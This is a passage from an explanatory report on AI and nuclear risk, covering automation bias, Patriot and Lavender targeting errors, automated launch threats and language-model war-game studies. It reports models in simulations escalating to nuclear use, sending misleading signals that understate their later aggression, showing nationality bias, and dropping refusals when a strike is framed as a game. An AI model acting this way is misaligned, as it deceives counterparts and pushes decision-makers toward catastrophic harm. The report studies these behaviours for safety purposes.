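Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion, or unwarranted distrust of a machine, much the more common error. But this figure may include rounds it shouldn't. They describe it as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet they count 1,592 such rounds for the public, close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560). If the count does include them all, many of the supposed rejections came from people whose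 first answer was right and who had no reason to switch.

The experiment can't show whether training explains the cadets' better result, though it may. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and they did so three years after the public sample, when AI was more familiar. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds against 4.6%). This is sensible if the description is true, but a contractor's exaggerated claims about testing could presumably mislead them.

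Both experiments may understate the problem because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer at a warning console may see the software's conclusion first. The experiments also covered only errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, but not errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

Better software may help less than expected. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. So *a* can rise as *e* falls.

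### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system among weapons that can select and attack targets under set conditions without a person firing each shot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

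On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar picked it up. The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but it received no valid reply. The crew therefore believed a missile was heading for their radar, and they had very little time to act. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. On 2 April the Patriot system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died when the aircraft was shot down.

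Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated decision aid made an error, and the Army's practice of defaulting to the automated settings made that error more likely to cause deaths. In the Tornado case, the crew could have refused to fire, but they had little basis for doing so because their evidence came from the same equipment that had made the mistake.

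*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's air defences with the Navy's Aegis system. Both were highly automated, but the Army's procedures favoured the system's judgement and the Navy's favoured the human's. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace the difference to training, doctrine and certification. An army can therefore build automation bias into its routines, whatever the temperament of the soldier operating the system.

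The Navy's approach did not prevent disaster either. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. A rule that people should overrule the machine whenever they are in doubt would not have made this accident less likely.

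Long quiet periods also make supervision difficult. *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, argues that someone whose only job is to approve a machine's actions will lose concentration and eventually the skill to supervise it. Nuclear warning is an extreme case, because an officer may serve for years without seeing a real attack.

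### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

In recent wars, people have used predictive software under pressure, though the public evidence is uneven. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that Israel has used two decision-support systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. There is dispute over how carefully officers checked the recommendations.

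In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on the Lavender system, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They alleged that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked before authorising a strike, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that pace and error rate, one officer could approve 180 names an hour, about 18 of them wrongly. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the software as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence.

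Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they attribute the results to the confidence level Israeli commanders were willing to accept. This is a choice of threshold, like the one in the launch classifier. If they are right, automation bias among junior officers was not the main problem, and more careful reviewers would have made limited difference while the commanders' rules stayed the same. Both explanations could be partly true.

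In the 2026 war against Iran, the main American system was reportedly Maven Smart System, which combines data and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Before the war, about twenty people in an Army corps had used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than two thousand support staff. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, drawing on a Bloomberg report from March 2026, write that US Central Command used Maven extensively against Iran. It got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days this once took, and helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

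These claims cover speed and volume, but not how many of the targets were wrong, how long anyone spent checking each one, or whether a particular mistaken strike began with the software. A faster system might give commanders more time to examine doubtful cases, or it might lead them to approve more strikes. The staffing figures suggest that far fewer people may now see a target before a commander does, which would leave fewer chances to catch an error.

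Conventional targeting also affects nuclear risk. In a war between two nuclear states, a mistaken conventional strike on a missile base or command post could look like the start of an attempt to disarm the enemy. The Lima pledge would not apply to that strike, because no one would have decided to use a nuclear weapon.

### Giving up control on purpose

So far the loss of human control has been an accident or a side effect. A state might also want to give up some control to make a nuclear threat more credible, because an enemy may doubt that any sane leader would carry it out.

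During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. The officer still had to decide whether to launch. The system may still be active in some form.

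Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Perimeter's purpose was defensive. It was supposed to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed the Soviet leadership. There is a reasonable case that this made a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who trust that retaliation will follow have less need to act on a doubtful warning. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system. But Perimeter relied on a broken communications link as evidence that the leaders were dead, and an explosion could break that link without killing anyone in the government.

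Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about the offensive use of automatic launch systems. They start from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on brinkmanship, the deliberate raising of the risk of a shared disaster to make an opponent give way. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. An automatic launch system could put the same pressure on an opponent, because a computer will carry out a suicidal threat unless someone has programmed it not to.

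Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO attacks Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically when early-warning systems detected the NATO attack. They asked people how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and whether they would support the attack.

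The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 British citizens. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the red line (20% against 10.9%). But support for crossing it remained between 42% and 47%.

The second experiment had about 1,060 participants and used milder wording that left out the explicit statement that a computer, not Putin, would have the final say. In the third, 117 members of Parliament each saw both versions. The results for these two experiments come from an earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*.

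| Group | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to cross the red line | Belief that an accidental launch was likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | 0.56 points higher, not significant | 0.18 points lower on a 7-point scale | 1.61 points higher, not significant |

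*Effect of the automated threat compared with the threat under Putin's control.*

The MPs gave nearly the same estimate of the danger for both threats, 39.1% for the automated version and 38.5% for the other. Yet automation made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when they couldn't reason with the other side's decision-maker, or may have expected the public to forgive them more easily for backing down from a machine.

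This is fairly weak evidence that automation would help a state coerce real governments. The effect on the MPs was small, and the result on the 7-point scale has a p-value of about 0.04. The preprint's tests appear to be one-sided, so they could detect only an effect in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold, although the 9-point difference would still be significant. The scenario also assumed that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real government might struggle to prove that its system was on without revealing secrets that an enemy could use to disable it.

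The danger to the state making the threat is much easier to see. In this scenario, an early-warning system triggers a nuclear launch when it detects missiles or aircraft, so a false alarm would lead straight to a launch. In the earlier formula, *a* would equal 1. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that leaders may be reluctant to accept that risk and the loss of personal control. But a leader who was losing a war might be tempted to accept both, which is a good reason to want a pledge from Russia, even one as limited as the Lima statement.

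### Reviews, time and second opinions

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of a state's nuclear and related systems, meant to make them as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wants all nuclear states to conduct reviews that cover AI. She warns that AI may undermine three assumptions that older reviews could be based on: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately.

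A review is well suited to finding the kind of fault that contributed to the Patriot shootings, such as a default setting that nobody has questioned or a crew with no separate source of information. Each state can conduct its own review without a treaty or an agreement with its rivals. Reviewers would also need access to systems outside the nuclear command, because an AI tool in an ordinary intelligence office might supply the assessment a president relies on. They would have to repeat the review whenever a supplier made a major change to a model, which could happen much more often than periodic reviews are scheduled.

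Reviewers could measure *a* directly by giving crews realistic false warnings in exercises. If a crew rejected 59 in a row, and the trials were independent, reviewers could be 95% confident that the crew accepts fewer than 5% of such warnings. This is far more practical than measuring the sensors' false-alarm rate, which would take thousands of years. The exercises would also have to include simulations of genuine attacks, because otherwise a crew could score perfectly by rejecting every warning. They would have to be kept strictly separate from the live system, since test data caused the alarm of November 1979. Even then, a crew that performs well in a drill may not perform well in a crisis.

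Training is an easier remedy, and many governments already endorse it in principle. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges states to train personnel in the limits of these systems and to reduce automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users and regular reviews of the organisation's rules. The West Point results are encouraging, but cadets identifying aircraft in a survey face very different conditions from a president and a few advisers woken in the night.

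Independent confirmation probably offers more protection, although a second officer adds little without separate evidence. An officer who sees only the raw radar data and records a judgement before learning the software's conclusion is a much better check. If two people each accepted 8.3% of wrong warnings and their errors were independent, both would accept the same wrong warning only about 0.7% of the time. Requiring both to agree also raises the chance of rejecting a real warning, so the rule should apply to decisions that a state can safely delay, above all the decision to launch.

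More time helps if people use it to get new evidence. Managers at the British Post Office had years to reconsider their trust in a faulty accounting system, but they kept trusting it over substantial evidence that the software was at fault, and the Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters as a result. In a nuclear crisis, even one extra hour could be valuable, because officers could check whether any warheads had landed. Leaders can risk waiting that long only if they trust their second-strike capability.

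## What do language models advise in simulated crises?

A leader who keeps the final decision over nuclear weapons may still choose from options that a language model has drafted. Researchers study what models would recommend by having them play through invented confrontations between states. They give a model a role, such as president of a nuclear power, and a briefing on the crisis, then have it pick an action from a menu. In the simplest tests, the model answers one question. In longer games, a program works out the results of both sides' actions, reports them and prompts the model for its next move, until one side wins or time runs out.

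A simulation's designers must decide which actions the models can take, what each action leads to and what counts as winning. Any of these choices can make the models look more or less warlike.

### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports the best-known simulation, which set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

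The players led two fictional states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while State Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention (its signal) and then chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's current signal or action before choosing its own.

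The menu had 30 actions. Payne gave each one a number for scoring but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Eight actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture (−5) to complete surrender (−95). Zero meant returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Diplomatic, economic and conventional military actions ran from 3 to 100. Nuclear actions ran from 125 (announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration) to 1,000 (attacking the enemy's capital and population centres).

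After each turn, the program shifted a territory score towards the side that had taken the higher-numbered action, in proportion to the difference between the two numbers. A lead of 5 points won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won.

The program also created accidents. Whenever a model chose an action of 125 or above, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

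### Threats, tactical strikes and all-out war

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Games in which either side reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Threat of strategic attack (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14%, both through accidents | 3 cases in total |

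*Results in Payne's tournament. Each model's percentages cover 14 appearances, with a game against its own copy counted twice.*

Most headlines used the 95% figure. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* presented it as the share of games in which at least one tactical weapon was detonated, or 20 of 21. That may be slightly too high, because Payne's category of "450 or above" includes two actions that are threats. Action 850 targets cities and demands surrender, and action 950 prepares a strategic strike as a last warning. A game with threats but no detonations could therefore count as tactical use. One of Payne's appendices mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three separate games that went no further, the true count would be 17 of 21, or 81%.

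The 95% figure is also the share of games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75% for tactical use and about half for strategic threats. These look like averages across players, which are 76% and 43%, rather than shares of games.

Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario whose briefing said that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction" and that success required decisive nuclear action. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725, and accidents raised both to 1,000, the value for strategic nuclear war.

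The program produced the accidental escalations, but some readers attributed them to the models. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, reports that unintended escalation occurred in 86% of the games and says the models went further than their own reasoning called for.

Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more frequent than it was. Players took about 650 actions. According to an appendix, 28 actions at 450 or above were followed by another turn, and the final turns could have added at most 42 more. So no more than about 11% of all actions were at 450 or above.

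### Deadlines and the missing concessions

Nine games had no time limit except a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2's median highest action was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. Claude won all six open-ended games against the other models but only two of six with deadlines.

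In a race for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It wrote in its reasoning that there was "no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to nuclear use was certain defeat. It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with deadlines. Excluding the game against its own copy, an exact test still gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the scenarios also differed. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included an expected first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. He does report that GPT-5.2 favoured de-escalation in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when no deadline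 was enforced, which is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took was to return forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of choices. A losing side sometimes reduced the violence but never offered anything. Threats usually did not make the other side back down. Of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", 77 (27%) preceded a milder action by the opponent on the next turn.

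The models' signals were often misleading. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but in the middle range, from 200 to 500, it acted more aggressively than it had signaled 70% of the time. Across all levels, Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time.

Payne finds the absence of concessions remarkable and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is that his rules discouraged concessions. A player who conceded while the other side attacked would lose territory, and territory decided the game. The victory rules did not reward a compromise that left both countries intact. The briefings also warned against concessions. In the alliance scenario, for example, the models were told that looking weak would cause a wave of defections to the rival.

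### Earlier experiments and newer models

Other models had escalated in such games before Payne's did. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that all five models tested showed some form of escalation. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. It was hard to predict when they would escalate. Some gave worrying justifications based on deterrence and striking first.

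Another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis with no nuclear options. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues say the study found that models can be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shift when the scenario changes. Payne goes further and calls the models significantly more aggressive. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, published a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, on foreign policy more broadly. Models in such tests differ widely in their recommendations, which also depend on the state they are advising.

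Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, published their nuclear benchmark in August 2026. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied which real state the model was advising. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model chose among not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

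Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was also tested in Payne's study, where it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every deadline game, but it almost never recommended using a nuclear weapon when asked a single question.

Part of that difference arises because each game contains many decisions. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns and two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. That is still well below the 81% to 95% in Payne's games, so something else must also have raised the rate.

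There is less evidence on newer models. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal blog post, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if doing so would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 0 of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American, 13 when they were French and 27 when they were Chinese. It chose to strike in 10 of 12 trials when advising the United States against China, but never when advising China against the United States. Fitoussi did not find the same pattern in the larger Claude Opus 5.5, and found a weaker version in the smaller Haiku 5.5. A few short prompts can't establish much about crisis advice, and this scenario involved no nuclear weapons. But the test does show a bias based on nationality, which Payne's study could not have revealed because its countries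 were fictional.

### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), the closest thing to a replication of Payne's study, suggests that escalation comes from how the game is set up. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear states, Red and Blue. In the first, the models set their own goals and wrote out their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. In the third, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis escalated and nuclear restraint broke down.

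They ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in both its free-form moves and its lack of assigned goals, so they say they can't tell which difference mattered. The benchmark suggests that a menu with nuclear options isn't enough to make models use them. Its models also chose from a menu, with two nuclear options out of five. A model choosing at random would have picked nuclear use 20% of the time, but none reached 2%.

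Jensen and colleagues also checked whether their answer options had forced models into answers they would not otherwise have given. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Models proposed 40 alternatives across all topics, and for 28 of them at least one of two expert reviewers matched the proposal to the model's usual answer. The options were more of a problem for arms control, where models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperation with conditions. Leaving out conditional offers will make models look less cooperative than they are.

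Dramatic wording had only a modest effect in the benchmark. Nuclear threats and use rose by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 8.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest effect for any model, when the text warned that the state's survival was at risk and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Payne's deadline games combined similar language with repeated moves and a rule that only territory counted. That winning condition is therefore the most likely source of much of the escalation, though this still needs a direct test. League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, changing only whether it has an assigned goal and whether it chooses from a menu.

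*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more of the blame on training data. Classic books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials' private doubts rarely appear in the texts that models learn from. But if this were the main cause, models should also have used nuclear weapons readily in the benchmark and in League and Dawson's first two games. The theory fits the models' frequent threats better than their actual use of nuclear weapons.

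Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the simulated crisis. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the board. The leaders in Payne's simulation, a young Harvard-educated president and a premier of humble origins, closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne replies that models copying the Cold War should have stopped short of nuclear use, as the real leaders did. That is a fair reply to the charge that the models copied history, but they could also have copied strategy books, which discuss limited nuclear war at length.

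Another objection is that models may treat the exercise as fiction. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. The rules of that game also favoured a launch, which destroyed the opponent and won outright. A model might be more cautious if it recognised that a crisis was real. But military staff prepare many of their plans in exercises, and an officer could easily describe a real problem to a model as hypothetical. Refusals were also rare in the benchmark, which asked for recommendations to real states.

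A model's advice can also vary with the language it reasons in and between repeats of the same question. Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of earlier work. In their own benchmark, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% of the questions its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore receive very different advice.

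The models' recommendations varied more with the state being advised than with the dramatic wording. On average, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This gap may reflect differences in the two states' forces and policies rather than bias. In some answers for China, for example, models cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

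Other simulations have produced less alarming results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes model simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and most games ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage. Together, the experiments don't support a single escalation rate for language models, and they show that a model that seems restrained under one set of rules can become very aggressive under another. This is a good reason to test a military system with the goals and instructions it will have in use.

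### From a model's answer to a leader's decision

No state is known to have handed a nuclear decision to a language model. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control. Their count includes Russia, which Schwartz and Horowitz leave out. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Critics therefore see his tournament as a study of a situation that governments have already ruled out.

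But the models could influence the people who make the decisions. Armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and planning, and language models are entering this work. Tong Zhao, a security researcher quoted by Jacobs, says that major powers already use AI in war games, although it is uncertain how far they use it in military decisions. An analyst might ask a model to summarise an enemy's intentions, and a planner might ask it for three possible responses. If the model regularly included a nuclear threat among them, leaders would consider that option more often, even if they delegated no decisions to it.

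A simple model shows what researchers would need to know. Let *h* be the chance that a leader would choose a nuclear threat without advice, *m* the chance that the language model recommends one, and *w* the weight of the advice, meaning the chance that the leader adopts the recommendation instead of relying on independent judgement. The chance of a threat with advice is then:

(1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *m*

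Suppose *h* is 5%, *m* is 20% and *w* is 25%. The chance of a threat then rises from 5% to 8.75%. If *m* were lower than *h*, the advice would make leaders more cautious. Jensen and colleagues measured *m* for their scenarios, but they did not measure *w*, and they have no estimate of *h* because they have no human answers to the same questions.

The aircraft-identification experiments by Horowitz, Kahn and their colleagues measured something close to *w*, but their task, unlike a crisis, took seconds and had a right answer. Automation bias could make people follow bad advice, while distrust of machines or horror at nuclear war could make them ignore it.

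Human players also tend to act more readily in games than they would in reality, according to League and Dawson. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 US war game with human players that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The outcome shocked the players and helped turn US policymakers against the belief that they could keep a nuclear war limited. Researchers therefore need to have people play the same game under the same rules to find out whether models are unusually aggressive.

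CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes war games for people with at least ten years of national security experience, designed to study how AI could affect a crisis between nuclear powers. A study of advice could recruit similar players and randomly divide them into four groups, all with the same intelligence about the crisis. The first group would receive no recommendations, the second would receive them from human staff, the third from a restrained version of a language model, and the fourth from a version of the same model that often suggested threats. Comparing the last two groups would show how much the model's tendency to suggest threats changes what players do. Comparing them with the second group would show whether players treat a machine's advice differently from a person's.

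Such a study would need about 700 independent decisions in each of the two groups being compared to detect a rise from 5% to 8.75% with 80% power at the usual significance level. Few senior officials have time to take part, but officers at staff colleges could each work through several scenarios, though repeated answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. Some officers should record a decision before seeing any advice and others should see the advice first, because planners who start from a model's options may not think of others.

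## Can forecasting an enemy's attack help to bring on war?

Leaders in a crisis need to estimate what the enemy is about to do. In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began trying to get that estimate from a computer model called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Most public knowledge of the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

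### A score for Soviet power

VRYAN measured what Soviet officials called the correlation of forces, the overall balance of military, economic and political power. According to the Board, the KGB developed it in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements. The designers fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power on the same scale. They thought that at 60 the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike, but they wanted 70 for a comfortable margin. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, reportedly received assessments based on the model once a month.

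The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger. The score therefore estimated how tempting an attack might look, and it could fall because Soviet factories were doing badly, even if nobody in Washington was planning an attack. By 1984 it had dropped to 45. If it fell below the critical threshold of 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks, but the source of that claim is deleted. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the model, and it thought nobody had tied the model to military operations.

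Military and economic specialists built the VRYAN model, reportedly around the factors they believed had decided the Second World War. Its weights were not learned, and they could not have been fitted to examples of American nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union, because there were none.

The Board suspected that Soviet leaders found such a model persuasive because almost all of them had trained as engineers. A low score was more dangerous because, according to Soviet military doctrine, the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first would gain an overwhelming advantage. A leader who believed an attack was coming therefore had a reason not to wait for it.

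### Agents, indicators and a vicious circle

The KGB also told its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack, in an effort usually called Project RYaN. In February 1983 it sent its London station a telegram listing seven immediate tasks and thirteen for later, including checking stocks in blood banks and watching the heads of churches and banks. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, in which Schaefer, Jones and Fischer present files from East Germany's Stasi, describes a later catalogue of 292 indicators, one of which concerned the White House car park.

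Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described a vicious circle in which officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it, and headquarters then took alarm and demanded more. For example, if each of 292 indicators had a 5% chance of looking abnormal in any week for innocent reasons, about 15 would look abnormal in an ordinary week. If officers reported only those 15, headquarters would not know that the other 277 were normal.

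Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no sign in the files that either service ranked the indicators, gave them numerical weights or decided how many would amount to a warning. The files also record software problems that the two services apparently never solved. It is therefore unclear how much of the agents' reporting entered the computer model that the Board described. There may have been two systems with similar names, one an older score of national power and the other a newer attempt to computerise a checklist.

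American intelligence may have made this vicious circle worse. The FBI noted that US agencies had given some of their double agents material about military programmes, and that the Soviets could take this material as evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack.

### How close was war in 1983?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. It came six weeks after Petrov dismissed the satellite alarm. NATO was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, which by Soviet calculations would cut the warning of a first strike on Moscow to about 8 minutes. During the exercise the Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, saw the alert and instructed American forces not to raise their readiness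 in response.

The Board concluded that in 1983 Washington might inadvertently have put relations between the two countries "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2018) later published Soviet documents supporting the view that the fear was real. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. A week after Able Archer, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for attack. Kaplan (2021), writing in Slate about newly released American documents, argued that the two countries had come closer to nuclear war than historians had known. Intelligence released that year suggests that a Soviet air commander in Eastern Europe ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

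The historian Simon Miles rejects the story of a near-war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he uses Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak records to argue that RYaN was still a research project in November 1983. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made, and the two services did not finish the list of indicators until 1986. Miles traces most of the evidence for a near-war to Gordievsky, whose published documents don't link RYaN to Able Archer. Soviet-bloc observers had watched similar exercises every year. Andropov told the head of the Stasi in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

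Miles's evidence about RYaN is strong, but closed Russian archives could still contradict it. The National Security Archive, which disagrees with him, accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. Most likely, parts of the Soviet forces went on alert while the leaders in Moscow were not about to attack. The alert could still have been dangerous if an accident had happened or if American forces had gone on alert too.

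The evidence that a computer forecast caused the alert is much weaker. The Board dates the score of 45 to 1984, and the KGB did not set up a dedicated RYaN division until July of that year. VRYAN shows that a nuclear state was willing to score its fear of attack and set a threshold for that score, but not that the score nearly started a war.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey of the field, notes that this can make a prediction either wrong or self-fulfilling. A forecast of attack turns out wrong if it leads a state to build defences that deter the enemy, but it comes true if the state's preparations provoke the enemy into striking.

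Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put the idea into mathematical form. Engineers normally choose a model's parameters, *θ*, to minimise its average error on a fixed distribution of cases. When predictions are performative, the distribution depends on the model, so the quantity to minimise is:

PR(*θ*) = the average of loss(*θ*; *z*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

*D*(*θ*) is the distribution of cases that arises once people start using the model.

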